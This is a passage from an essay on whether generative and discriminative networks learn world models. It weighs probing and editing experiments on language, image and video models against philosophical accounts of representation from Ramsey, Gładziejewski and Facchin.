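| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For places in the world, the larger model's probe scores 0.91 and a prediction from spelling scores 0.61, so the probe closes about 77 per cent of the gap between spelling and a perfect score of 1. Llama-2 has therefore learned a good deal about where places are. For New York City, the probes do no better than spelling, so they provide no evidence of a street-level map. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole boroughs out of the training data, the probes located places in those boroughs only slightly better than chance.

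Garg applied the same check to work by Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found directions in language models' activations that separate true statements from false ones. On statements that compare the sizes of two numbers, a classifier that used only the wording was 97 to 99 per cent accurate. But after training on number comparisons, the published probes judged Spanish–English translations with 97 per cent accuracy, while the wording classifier was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models therefore encode something that true statements about numbers and true statements about translations have in common.

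Another set of published probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probe scores don't show whether the chatbot represents the user.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

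Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that researchers should also test whether a network's knowledge is coherent. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from Manhattan taxi rides. Almost every turn the transformers generated was possible. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the generated directions contained nonexistent streets, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

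Their tests use the limits that a street map places on what can follow from each position. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. If they lead to different corners, some continuation should be possible after one but not the other. A network can fail these tests even if each of its most probable turns is legal.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, repeated the tests on newly trained transformers. The one trained in the ordinary way generated valid routes 99.3 per cent of the time, and a linear probe identified the current location from its activations with 92.6 per cent accuracy. But when two routes reached the same corner with the same destination, the model assigned a probability above 1 per cent after one route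 to only 10.8 per cent of the continuations it generated after the other. It also identified only 21 per cent of the continuations that were legal after one route but not another. When each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by another legal turn, only 69.2 per cent of its routes reached their destination.

By the standards of the earlier experiments, the probe's result of 92.6 per cent would be good evidence that the transformer represents its location. But the transformer treated the two routes differently, whereas a traveller who knew the location and had a correct map would treat them alike. The activations evidently contain the location, along with much else about the route that also influences the predictions.

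Zhong and colleagues tried to improve coherence by training transformers to predict up to eight tokens ahead and to keep their forecasts close to the activations that the later tokens produced. The proportion of shared continuations rose to 14.3 per cent, and 73.3 per cent of routes remained valid after the random turns. A model with a correct map would score 100 per cent on both measures.

The training data may explain some of this failure. All these transformers learned from shortest routes, which rarely show what happens after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found that transformers trained on random routes had more coherent maps. They found a similar difference in Othello, as Cao and colleagues recount. Othello-GPT trained on random games treats different lists of moves alike if they lead to the same board. A version trained on championship games doesn't, and it produces mostly invalid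 games if someone replaces even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The two versions had the same training objective, but there were fewer championship games, and their players chose moves strategically.

### Planetary orbits and the law of force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues later tested what a trained network carries over to a new task. They trained networks further on small sets of inputs paired with randomly generated outputs, then examined the networks' outputs for new inputs. A network that organises Othello games by their boards should give the same output for any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. Networks that had played legal moves nearly 100 per cent of the time did not do this reliably. They tended to give similar outputs for different boards if the same moves were legal next.

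This is roughly what we would expect from the theory of prediction. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction now, even if they will require different ones later. A transformer does not have to prepare for those later differences, because it can return to the full list of moves played so far when it makes each later prediction.

The best-known experiment in the paper concerns planets. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions very accurately, including in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. According to Newton's law, this force is

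F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. When the researchers used a program to find a formula that fitted the transformer's outputs, the result did not resemble Newton's law and had no physical meaning. A different sample of solar systems produced a different formula.

Predicting orbits doesn't require knowledge of forces. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a transformer that sees a long stretch of an orbit can fit a curve and extend it. The experiment also can't prove that the transformer had no information about forces, since further training may fail to extract information that a network stores in a form that is hard to use.

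Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the result depends on how people build and train the transformer. When they trained it to predict continuous positions, and added noise to its inputs so that it would learn to cope with its own errors, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted its context to the most recent positions, they could find forces in its activations. The reason is easy to see from an approximate formula for the next position:

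x_next ≈ 2x_now − x_before + a(Δt)²

Here Δt is the time between observations and a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so a transformer given only these has to compute the acceleration in some form. A transformer with a long context can fit an ellipse instead.

### Image and video generators

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained without any information about depth, encodes it anyway. Linear probes on its activations could predict how far away each part of the scene was, and which parts belonged to the main object rather than the background. The probes worked even early in the process of removing noise, when people could hardly make anything out in the unfinished picture. When the researchers edited the activations to move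 the main object, it moved in the finished picture, so the generator uses at least some of this information.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) warn in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a badly organised network can still draw a perfect picture. They compared two sets of small networks that draw the same pictures, such as a skull. The first set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly picked pictures they liked and the site created variations on the networks behind them. The researchers trained the second set by gradient descent to reproduce the finished pictures. Changing a single weight in a Picbreeder network could open and close the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the trained networks distorted the picture haphazardly. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations "fractured", because they split up things that belong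 together, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, and "entangled", because they mix up things that are separate.

It is unclear how far this result extends to larger systems. Each of these networks draws only one picture, by calculating the brightness at each point from its coordinates, and does not model how pictures are distributed. The network trained by gradient descent to draw a skull never had to draw one with its mouth open, so training did not favour a separate control for the mouth. A generator trained on millions of faces has to account for such variation. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, but their experiments do not test this.

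Most tests of video generators assess only the output. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, point out that producing plausible video is different from tracking objects and their states internally. Still, consistent errors in the output can reveal what a generator has failed to learn. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video diffusion models on simple simulations of moving and colliding shapes. The models were nearly perfect on motions within the range they had seen, but failed on speeds and sizes outside it. They appeared to imitate the most similar training video, matching by colour more than by shape. For example, a ball in the colour of the training squares could turn into a square as it moved.

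Commercial systems had similar problems with real objects in early 2025. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed physical events such as collisions and spilling liquids, gave several generators the beginning of each video, and compared their continuations with what happened. On a scale where 100 stands for the agreement between two recordings of the same event, the best generator scored below 30. Videos that looked realistic did not necessarily get the physics right. OpenAI's Sora made some of the most realistic-looking videos but got one of the lowest scores. In September 2025, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues reported that Google's Veo 3 could solve small mazes and simulate the use of tools without being trained for those tasks, and that it did much better than Veo 2 from the year before.

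Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) compared networks that predict pixels with V-JEPA, which predicts abstract features and can't generate video. They showed the networks pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, for instance because an object vanished behind a screen, and measured which video caused larger prediction errors. V-JEPA's errors were larger for the impossible video 98 per cent of the time on one benchmark, while the networks that predicted pixels were closer to chance. Pixel errors may be a poor way to detect violations of physics, because unpredictable details such as texture contribute so much to them. Even so, a network evidently doesn't need to generate video to learn that objects persist when they are out of sight.

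### Maps that language models build from a prompt

Language models can also learn about a small world from a prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied this with grids in which each position was named after a fruit. The prompt contained a random walk, a list of 48 to 80 fruits in which each was next to the one before it on the grid. The prompt did not include the grid itself. The model then received a few pairs of fruits as examples of moving two steps to the right, and had to apply the same move to a new fruit.

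Lepori and colleagues had found that language models do badly at this task even when their activations reflect the layout of the grid. Matsutani and colleagues put complete worked examples before the question. Each example had its own random walk and its own arrangement of fruits, so the model couldn't copy the answer. Accuracy rose as they increased the number of examples from none to 32, and nine models from seven families improved.

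Probes predicted which fruits were neighbours about equally well however many examples the prompt contained, so the examples did not give the model a better map. However, a probe trained on prompts with many examples could not correctly read the grid from prompts without any, so the examples had moved the map to different directions in the activations. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the correct answer more than erasing random directions of the same size did, and this difference was larger when the prompt included worked examples.

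The same information was therefore available in both cases, but the model relied on it more in one. Matsutani and colleagues caution that the model still used the map only partially, and that the examples may also have helped in other ways, such as by leading it to rule out unlikely fruits.

### Object detectors in scene classifiers

Discriminative networks also learn about things for which they have no labels. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined networks trained only to name the type of scene in a photograph, such as a bedroom or a street. They covered small patches of each photograph to find which parts made a given unit respond, then asked people to describe what those parts had in common. Many units in the later layers responded to particular objects, such as beds or lamps. Detecting objects helps a network name the scene, since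 a bed is good evidence that a room is a bedroom.

*Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such a classifier uses its object detectors. Four of the units most important for recognising ski resorts responded to things such as snow and mountains. When these four were switched off, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from about 81 to 64 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Switching off the 20 most important units reduced it to about 54 per cent, while accuracy across all types of scene hardly changed.

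The same study also found units for particular objects, including trees and doors, in a GAN, the kind of generator that learns by trying to fool a classifier. Switching off the tree units removed trees from generated pictures of churches, and the generator usually filled the gaps with the buildings behind them. Switching on the door units added a door to a wall but had little effect in the sky. The GAN evidently had information about where doors belong, which the experiments on the classifier did not test for. But both networks had learned to detect objects without labels for them and relied on these detectors.

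*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024) compared how well probes could read depth from many image networks. DINOv2, which learns features that stay the same across different views of a picture, did best, followed by Stable Diffusion. A network trained to reconstruct missing pixels did poorly, and so did CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Neither of the two best networks had learned from labels, but only Stable Diffusion can generate pictures. The networks also differed in size, architecture and training data, so the ranking can't show how much of the difference in performance came from the training objective.

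### Whether the training objective makes the difference

A fair comparison would train two networks of the same size and design on the same inputs, one to generate the data and the other to label them, and then probe both. The closest example uses an older kind of language network. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) varied the training objective while keeping the architecture and the amount and type of text constant. Probes for parts of speech and sentence structure did better on networks trained to predict the next word than on networks trained to translate. A translator is a discriminative model of the text it reads because it learns the probability of the output given the input, although its "labels" are whole sentences. But probes trained on plenty of examples also did surprisingly well on untrained networks, so some of each score came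 from the probe.

In the CivilComments experiment, by contrast, learning to predict the comments as well as their labels did not make the model less reliant on shortcuts. But nobody probed its activations, so the generative version may have learned features it did not use for labelling.

Othello-GPT, the best-known example of a world model in a generator, can't settle the question because next-token prediction is also classification. The input is the moves so far, and the label is the next move. The network learns the state of the board because the board determines which moves are legal. A network trained on the same games to predict only whether the first player would win might learn less about individual squares, because it would have one label per game instead of up to 60.

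Classifiers learn unlabelled objects when the labels depend on them, and generators can lack a coherent map or a law of force when they can predict well without one. The available experiments therefore don't support the view that the type of training, generative or discriminative, alone determines whether a network learns a world model. Generative training still has a practical advantage because every word or pixel serves as a target without anyone having to label it, which usually gives a network more to account for. But even among networks that were all learning to predict what comes next, changing the data made a large difference in the taxi and Othello experiments, as did changing the context length in the planet experiments.

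## When an internal state counts as a representation

Researchers can read the state of an Othello board from a network's activations and change the network's moves by editing those activations. According to the second premise, such activations represent the board. But a thermostat would pass similar tests. Many contain a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms up and switches off the heating. Measuring the bend reveals the temperature, and bending the strip by hand switches off the heating even in a cold room. If this isn't enough for the strip to represent the temperature, then reading and editing activations alone can't show that a network represents anything.

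### The job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) asks what a state inside a brain or machine has to do to serve as a representation, and calls this the job description challenge. Ramsey began asking this question as a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s, when researchers there were developing neural networks. When Ramsey asked them how exactly the nodes in these networks functioned as representations, they often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

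*Demands on a representational theory*, the book's opening chapter, argues that a scientist who calls a neural state a representation has to describe it doing something that representations do. A scientist who doesn't is like a biologist who says an organ contains a pump, then explains that the pump works by absorbing a chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so the biologist has described a sponge and mislabeled it.

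Whether a state counts as a representation is a different question from what gives it its content (what it is about). A compass needle is about north because its position depends on the Earth's magnetic field. But it is a representation only because people use it to find their way, and someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing about that use. Driftwood on an empty beach might happen to trace the route to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until a person uses it as a map.

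In these examples, a person does the reading. A theory of the mind can't put a small reader inside the head, because it would then have to explain that reader's mind too. It has to explain how a state can function as a representation within a mechanism. Philosophers usually do this by analogy. They choose an object that everyone agrees is a representation, work out what it does for its users, and check whether the internal state does enough of the same things. Gładziejewski uses this method but adds that there may be other ways.

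### Detectors and maps

Ramsey borrows two kinds of sign from the philosopher Charles Peirce. Detectors are like tree rings, which are a sign of a tree's age because each year of growth causes another ring. Structural representations are like maps, which are a sign of the terrain because they share its structure.

The standard example of a detector is a type of cell in the frog's visual system that fires when a bug passes and makes the frog snap its tongue in that direction. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, a later chapter of the book, Ramsey argues that cognitive science has no use for the idea that detectors are representations. The cell works as a relay between the bug and the tongue, so the explanation loses nothing if we leave out the word "represents".

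The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known defence of detectors. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, sets it out in terms of probabilities. An internal state V indicates a condition T if

P(T|V) > P(T)

and V represents T if the system acquired V because V indicates T. The trouble is that the firing pin of a gun satisfies this definition. At a random moment it is very unlikely that someone has just pulled the trigger, but it is very likely at a moment when the pin is touching the cartridge. Gunsmiths include the pin because of this connection. Few people would conclude that guns contain representations, and a definition that includes firing pins will also include thermostats, smoke detectors and a great many other devices.

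Artiga, however, argues that detectors in animals, plants and bacteria are genuine representations, including those of a plant that traps insects when they touch the hairs on its leaves. *Representation Re-construed* excludes guns by adding the condition that scientists ascribe such representations only to systems they construe as organisms. Whether a trained network has representations would then depend partly on whether scientists see it as something like an organism. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, observes that philosophers on both sides of the debate keep returning to the same few "well-worn cases", including fly detectors.

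Ramsey thinks that maps meet the challenge, and illustrates this with two driverless cars on an S-shaped track. One car has a rod that turns the steering wheel away from the wall whenever the wall pushes the rod in. The other contains a groove in the shape of the track. As the car advances, a small rudder moves along the groove, and the front wheels turn to match the rudder's angle. Because the groove stands in for the track, this car would still follow the curve if someone removed the walls. The car with the rod would drive straight on, since the rod only reacts to the wall. If someone installed the groove for a different track, the car would turn in the wrong places, as a traveller does with the wrong map.

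Detectors seem to correspond to discriminative models, and maps to generative ones. A spam filter that flags every email containing "prize" is clearly a detector. Gładziejewski argues that the brain's generative model is not a detector, because its states come to correlate with the world in a different way. A bug detector's activity correlates with bugs because bugs cause it. In predictive coding, the correlation arises because the brain keeps correcting its own predictions. In a popular version of the theory, the signals that travel inward from the senses carry only the errors in those predictions.

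However, whether a model is generative does not determine whether its internal states are detectors or maps. The first depends on which probabilities the model estimates, and the second on how the system uses those states. A program that only answers whether two addresses are more than ten kilometres apart is discriminative, but it might find the answer by measuring distances on a stored map. A language model is generative by the statistical definition, but its activations result from the text it has just received, in a single pass from input to output, so by Gładziejewski's test they look more like detectors. Ramsey divides the cases differently. On his view, older theories that describe thinking as computation with symbols often contain maps, while neural-network theories mostly contain detectors, or weights that merely dispose the network to produce certain outputs.

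### Five conditions for language models

Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions from rival theories of representation and argue that the activations of language models meet all of them.

A representation has to carry information about its object. Dretske at first required that the state occur only if the object is present, while others require only that the object's presence be more probable given the state. Goldstein and Levinstein cite successful probes, such as the one that reads the board from Othello-GPT's activations, as evidence that models meet this condition.

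The state also has to affect what the system does, a condition taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Researchers can test for this by editing the activations. After the words "I ate these", a language model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If researchers change the model's encoding of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes the more probable word, the model was using that encoding.

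Fodor also required that representations interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face. It memorised answers at first, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it had a general method that placed the numbers on a circle. They also cite a test in which GPT-4's judgments about whether to call something a mop, like those of human subjects, depended more on its physical structure and how people used it than on what its maker intended. This evidence is the weakest part of their case, because adding on a circle is not how people usually reason, and the researchers who ran the mop test declined to conclude that GPT-4 had built a causal model.

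Structural theories require the relations among representations to mirror the relations among the things they represent. GPT-3, trained only on text, received examples that paired shades of red with the numbers computers use to specify them. It could then pair shades of blue with their numbers, which suggests it had learned how colours relate to one another. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure alone may not settle what a state is about, because different sets of things can have the same structure.

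Finally, teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that this function usually comes from natural selection. Toads have cells that respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with such cells caught more flies. Training also favours some internal states over others, since it keeps the weights that reduce the loss. Unlike mutation, training doesn't make its changes at random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why that should matter.

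A thermostat meets three of the conditions on this list. Its strip carries information about the temperature and causes the heating to switch off, and engineers put it there because it does both. If the thermostat doesn't represent the temperature, then information, causal effect and selection together are not enough for representation. In that case, the argument that language models represent the world depends on reasoning and structure, and the evidence about structure is stronger.

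### The argument that generative models are maps

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, describes the reasoning behind appeals to structure. People navigate with a map by exploiting its correspondence to the terrain, so if the brain exploits the same kind of correspondence, it should have the same kind of representation. Gładziejewski develops this idea into four conditions. A representation must be structurally similar to its target, guide action, work in the target's absence, and allow its user to detect errors. He requires all four because weaker definitions count too many things as representations. For example, a key has to fit the structure of its lock to work, but nobody thinks that keys represent locks.

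Structural similarity has an exact definition. Take a system with parts v₁, v₂ and so on, and a target with parts t₁, t₂ and so on. The two are structurally similar if we can pair at least some parts of the system one-to-one with parts of the target, and at least some relations R among the system's parts one-to-one with relations R′ among the target's parts, so that

if R holds between v₁ and v₂, then R′ holds between t₁ and t₂.

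On a map, R might be "is higher on the page" and R′ "is further north". The two relations can be very different. For example, maps often use colour to show height above sea level.

Gładziejewski claims that a generative model mirrors the causes of sensory signals in three respects. If an animal lives where real tigers are nine times as common as toy ones, its model should give "tiger" nine times the prior probability of "toy". The model should also make roaring probable given a tiger and improbable given a toy. Finally, it should capture how things affect one another over time, for example that a tiger makes people run and a toy does not.

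Such a model guides action because the animal's success depends on how well the model matches the world. An animal that mistakes a tiger for a toy may try to hug it. An inaccurate model can work once by chance, but over many encounters it will produce larger prediction errors than an accurate one.

A map can be used off-line, meaning in its target's absence, in two senses. A driver with satellite navigation prepares for turns that are still out of sight, but keeps checking the road. Gładziejewski thinks the brain's model works off-line in at least this sense, since it constantly predicts what comes next. A person in Europe who studies a map of Tokyo is much more detached from the terrain. Gładziejewski leaves open whether the brain uses its model in a comparable way when we dream or imagine.

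Map users usually can't check their map by looking down on the terrain, but they notice when they fail to reach their destination. According to predictive coding, a large prediction error similarly signals to the brain that something is wrong, though not what. A visitor lost in New York may have a bad map, or may have a good one but believe they are in Upper Manhattan when they are in Brooklyn. Likewise, the brain can respond to an error by revising its current guess about what is out there or the model it uses to make its guesses.

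### A graph is not a physical thing

Facchin argues that Gładziejewski has not shown that generative models are structurally similar to anything in the required sense. Gładziejewski holds that representations are real parts of a system rather than useful fictions. On that view, every representation has a vehicle, a physical thing that carries the content, such as ink on paper or activity in nerve cells. If a structural representation represents its target by resembling it, the vehicle itself must resemble the target, just as the ink on a map must be in the right places.

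Gładziejewski's case for the resemblance relies on treating the generative model as a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow for a dependence between two variables. The graph mirrors its target because it has an arrow exactly where one variable depends on another. But the graph is a mathematical object, and Facchin argues that its resemblance to the target therefore can't guide action, since mathematical objects don't cause anything. A resemblance that guides action would have to belong to the brain, and Facchin argues that Gładziejewski has not identified one there.

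Facchin rejects the obvious repair, which is to match the graph to the brain. Neuroscientists have published graphs of predictive coding that correspond to circuits in the cortex, so if the graphs resemble the world, the cortex should too. Facchin replies that these graphs show how signals pass through the brain and don't depict anything outside it, so there is no target for the cortex to resemble.

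Facchin also points out that an ordinary computer can run a generative model by manipulating symbols, which he does not regard as structural representations. This objection seems too strong, because the definition of structural similarity allows the relations among the parts to be causal. For example, a file could list towns in alphabetical order while the program's operations still link each town to its neighbours. Ramsey also counts symbols as representations when they stand in for the parts of something that a program models.

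### Superposition in the weights

A neural network seems to have the physical structure that a graph lacks, since its nodes and connections can be actual cells or circuits. Researchers often say that a network stores its generative model in its weights. Facchin argues that weights have the wrong kind of structure, because a network stores many things in the same weights, which philosophers call superposition.

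Suppose a network with two weights, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, calculates the distances to two villages. For Ashby, it receives the inputs (1, 1) and calculates 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 kilometres. For Barton, it receives (1, −1) and calculates 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1 kilometre. The network uses both weights for both distances, so raising w₁ to 3 changes the distances to 4 and 2 kilometres. We therefore can't pair the weights one-to-one with the villages, which the definition requires.

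Facchin shows that relaxing the definition to let one part stand for several things makes the content indeterminate. Suppose a single dot on a map stood for both Leeds and Derby, and lay above the dot for Sheffield. The map would count as accurate because Leeds is north of Sheffield, even though Derby is south of it. It would be wrong only if neither city were north of Sheffield, so nobody could say which city the dot was about.

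Facchin concludes from these arguments that generative models may be structural representations, but that nobody has yet justified the claim that they are.

The example of the villages also suggests a reply. The sum w₁ + w₂ is the distance to Ashby, and the difference w₁ − w₂ is the distance to Barton. If we treat these combinations as the parts, each one corresponds to a village, and the network calculates these same combinations when it answers. Facchin denies that either single weights or sets of weights map onto their targets in the required way, but superposition alone doesn't rule out a mapping from combinations. Such a mapping is harder to find in a large network, which may store so many things that the combinations interfere with one another.

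### Locating the map in the activations

Another option is to look for the map in the activations. The philosopher Paul Churchland holds that the space of all the activations a network can have mirrors the subject it was trained on. Facchin is willing to grant this, but objects that such a space is as abstract as a graph. A network is in only one of its possible states at any moment, so its user would have a map that showed one point at a time. The fractal of belief states that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers is an example of such a space. It becomes visible only when researchers plot activations from many sequences, and the network never contains the whole pattern at once.

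The objection is weaker when a single state has many parts. Othello-GPT encodes the whole board in its activations for one position, so the codes for different squares exist at the same time, as the towns on a printed map do.

Facchin also argues that the weights must be counted as part of the representation. Learning changes the weights and makes the network's representations more accurate, and he reasons that if those representations work by resemblance, whatever learning changes must be part of what resembles the target. But a printer can make more accurate maps by adjusting the press, and the press is not part of any map. The weights may be like the press, and the activations like the maps it prints.

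This comparison keeps the idea of a map only by changing the claim. The temporary state that a generative model produces would represent the board or the tiger, instead of the generative model itself. Gładziejewski also counts the model's standing knowledge as part of the representation, including how common tigers are and what they tend to do. In a neural network, most of that knowledge is in the weights.

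### Kiefer and Hohwy's appeal to functional role

The philosophers Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy look for the structure in the causal relations between patterns of brain activity. For example, if one pattern stands for rain and another for wet streets, the first tends to cause the second, much as rain causes wet streets. The network of patterns therefore mirrors the network of causes in the world. Each pattern gets its content from its functional role, meaning the patterns that cause it and the patterns it causes. The patterns and their causal relations are physical, so this proposal avoids the objection about graphs.

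Facchin finds other problems with this proposal. The map is now the whole brain, or at least the whole cortex, which is always in causal contact with the world, so the map can never work in the world's absence. The map also now includes the causal links between patterns, so it is hard to see how those links could be inferences that the brain draws from the map, as Kiefer and Hohwy want. If functional role already fixes what each pattern is about, the resemblance contributes nothing to its content.

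The complaint about absence depends on what we count as the representation. Facchin accepts that a single pattern can occur without its object, as when someone dreams of rain on a dry night, but he holds that the condition applies to the whole map. The complaint about functional role is a serious objection to the view that generative models are maps. It is much weaker against the second premise, which requires only that the states represent something, whether by resemblance or in some other way. Facchin allows for representation without resemblance. His hard drive encodes several drafts of his essay without being a draft, and a brain might likewise encode a generative model without resembling what it models.

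### Why similarity is cheap

Even a real physical similarity is easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that any collection with enough members can have any structure, because a relation is just a list of pairs. For example, we can assign each of four coins to a different town and say that one coin "outranks" another if its town is further north. The ranking of the coins then matches the order of the towns from south to north, and we could do the same with any other four towns, or with four planets. In *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, Facchin agrees that any two systems are structurally similar in some respect.

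For this reason the philosopher Nicholas Shea requires a similarity that the system can exploit. As Facchin explains it, the relations among the system's parts must systematically affect what the system computes next, and the things they mirror must matter to its task. The task is whatever natural selection, learning or a designer has given the system to do. The coins fail this test because nothing depends on how they rank. They would pass if a traveller laid them out in order and visited the towns in that order.

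The same requirement is why probe results need support from editing experiments. A probe alone may find a similarity as trivial as that of the coins, while a successful edit shows that the network uses the similarity.

Facchin applies the requirement, along with others, to a generative model small enough to inspect completely, a network that an engineer named Bovet built to control simple robots. The network learns to predict the state of each sensor and motor from changes in the others. For example, when the motors push forward, it predicts that the camera image will expand. When a prediction fails, the robot moves to bring about the predicted signals. This was enough for one robot to home in on a light. But the philosophers Facchin is answering require a representation to be about something definite in the outside world, and the network learned only correlations among the robot's own sensors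 and motors. He concludes that none of its parts is a representation by their standards, and thinks the result probably extends to more complex systems. It may not, because a robot with so few sensors has little need to represent anything beyond them.

Exploitation may also be too weak a requirement. The metal strip in a thermostat bends more as the room gets warmer, the switch depends on the bend, and the temperature matters to the thermostat's task. The strip therefore has an exploitable similarity to the room's temperature. Gładziejewski can still exclude the strip, since it doesn't work without a temperature to respond to and can't detect its own errors. But Facchin argues, in his paper on the job description challenge, that some detectors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions, and that structural representations therefore fail the challenge for the same reason detectors do.

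Someone who agrees that the two are alike could instead accept, with Artiga, that detectors represent things too. Morgan (2014), in *Representations gone mental*, takes a position in between. He argues that structural representations may be genuine representations, but that they also occur in plants and so are not distinctively mental. This causes little trouble for the second premise, because a representation in a plant is still a representation, but it is a reason for caution about the third, which infers beliefs from representations.

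### Othello-GPT and a digit classifier

Gładziejewski's conditions give different results for Othello-GPT and for an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits.

Othello-GPT has a separate code for each square of the board, and relations between the codes match relations on the board. If two discs belong to the same player, their squares' codes have the same value, and the neurons that pick out legal moves combine the codes of squares that lie in a line. Editing the codes changes the moves the network predicts, so the network uses this structure. It therefore meets the structural similarity condition. It also meets the condition of guiding action if choosing a move counts as an action.

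A digit classifier turns a picture into ten scores. The unit for 7 responds to sevens, as a detector would, and the arrangement of the ten units does not place 7 between 6 and 8. The classifier's earlier layers may be more like a map. In many image networks, the units in these layers form a grid, so that units near the top respond to strokes near the top of the picture. Later layers can use this arrangement to tell a 9, with its loop at the top, from a 6. The grid therefore has an exploitable similarity to the marks on the page, though not to the numbers, and this similarity guides the choice of label.

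Othello-GPT and the digit classifier differ most in what they can do without their target. Othello-GPT receives only the moves, so it has to track changes in disc colour that the input doesn't mention. It can also play out a game by taking its own moves as input, with no board except the one it tracks. The digit classifier does nothing comparable, because it processes only the picture it receives. A generative model of digits could draw a seven from the label "7" alone. Generative training therefore brings a model closer to a map on this condition, although a classifier with a memory for earlier pictures might also meet the condition.

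Neither network clearly detects its own errors. A separate program corrects their weights during training, but once training ends, no signal reaches Othello-GPT when it makes an illegal move. The closest it comes to detecting an error is when its later layers partly undo an edit to an earlier layer, because the list of moves still implies the original board. This correction happens before the network outputs a move, whereas Gładziejewski's map users discover their mistakes when their actions fail.

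Othello-GPT thus falls short of Gładziejewski's full standard, but it can meet a weaker one, on which a representation must be capable of being wrong without its user necessarily finding out. Even simple systems can be wrong in some sense. A digit classifier can label a careless 1 as a 7, and a thermostat next to a candle will switch off the heating in a cold room. But when researchers edit Othello-GPT's internal encoding of one disc, the network combines the false information with correct information about the other discs and chooses moves that would be legal if the disc had really changed colour. A traveller whose map misplaces one bridge makes the same kind of mistake by planning a sensible route that crosses the river where there is no bridge.

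## Whether a model trained on text or images represents the world or only its data

When researchers edit Othello-GPT's internal representation of a disc and the model then predicts the wrong moves, we can call this a mistake about the board because its training data record only games of Othello. Ordinary text, by contrast, contains information about the world but also has patterns of its own, and a language model's internal states might represent either.

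One such state is a weighted sum of Llama-2's activations, called a direction, from which Gurnee and Tegmark's probes read a place's latitude. The spelling of place names does not fully explain why this works, but the words that appear near them might. Names of northern towns probably occur near "snow" and "ski" more often than names of southern towns, so a direction that tracked neighbouring words would also rise with latitude. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the probe results compelling evidence that the model represents space, but a sceptic can accept all the measurements and reply that the direction is only about words.

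The two interpretations differ on what counts as a mistake. Suppose that Marby, an invented town, lies at 50 degrees north, but an encyclopedia gives its latitude as 60 and hundreds of websites copy the error. The model's activation for Marby has a value along the direction that corresponds to 60 degrees. The model is wrong about Marby if the direction represents latitude, but right if it represents which words appear with a name, because "Marby" does appear with "60 degrees north". Editing the direction would not show which interpretation is correct, since under either one the edit could change the model's answers about which towns are further north.

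### Why the direction might be only about words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. A program can link the symbol "north" to "cold" and "cold" to "snow", but the people who read these symbols supply their meaning, and adding more symbols does not change that. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same problem for language models, which calculate with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols.

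Bender and Koller (2020) illustrate the worry with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people. It has never seen a coconut or a tree. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when someone asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a version in which nobody ever notices the octopus. Even then, its messages seem to mean something only to the islanders.

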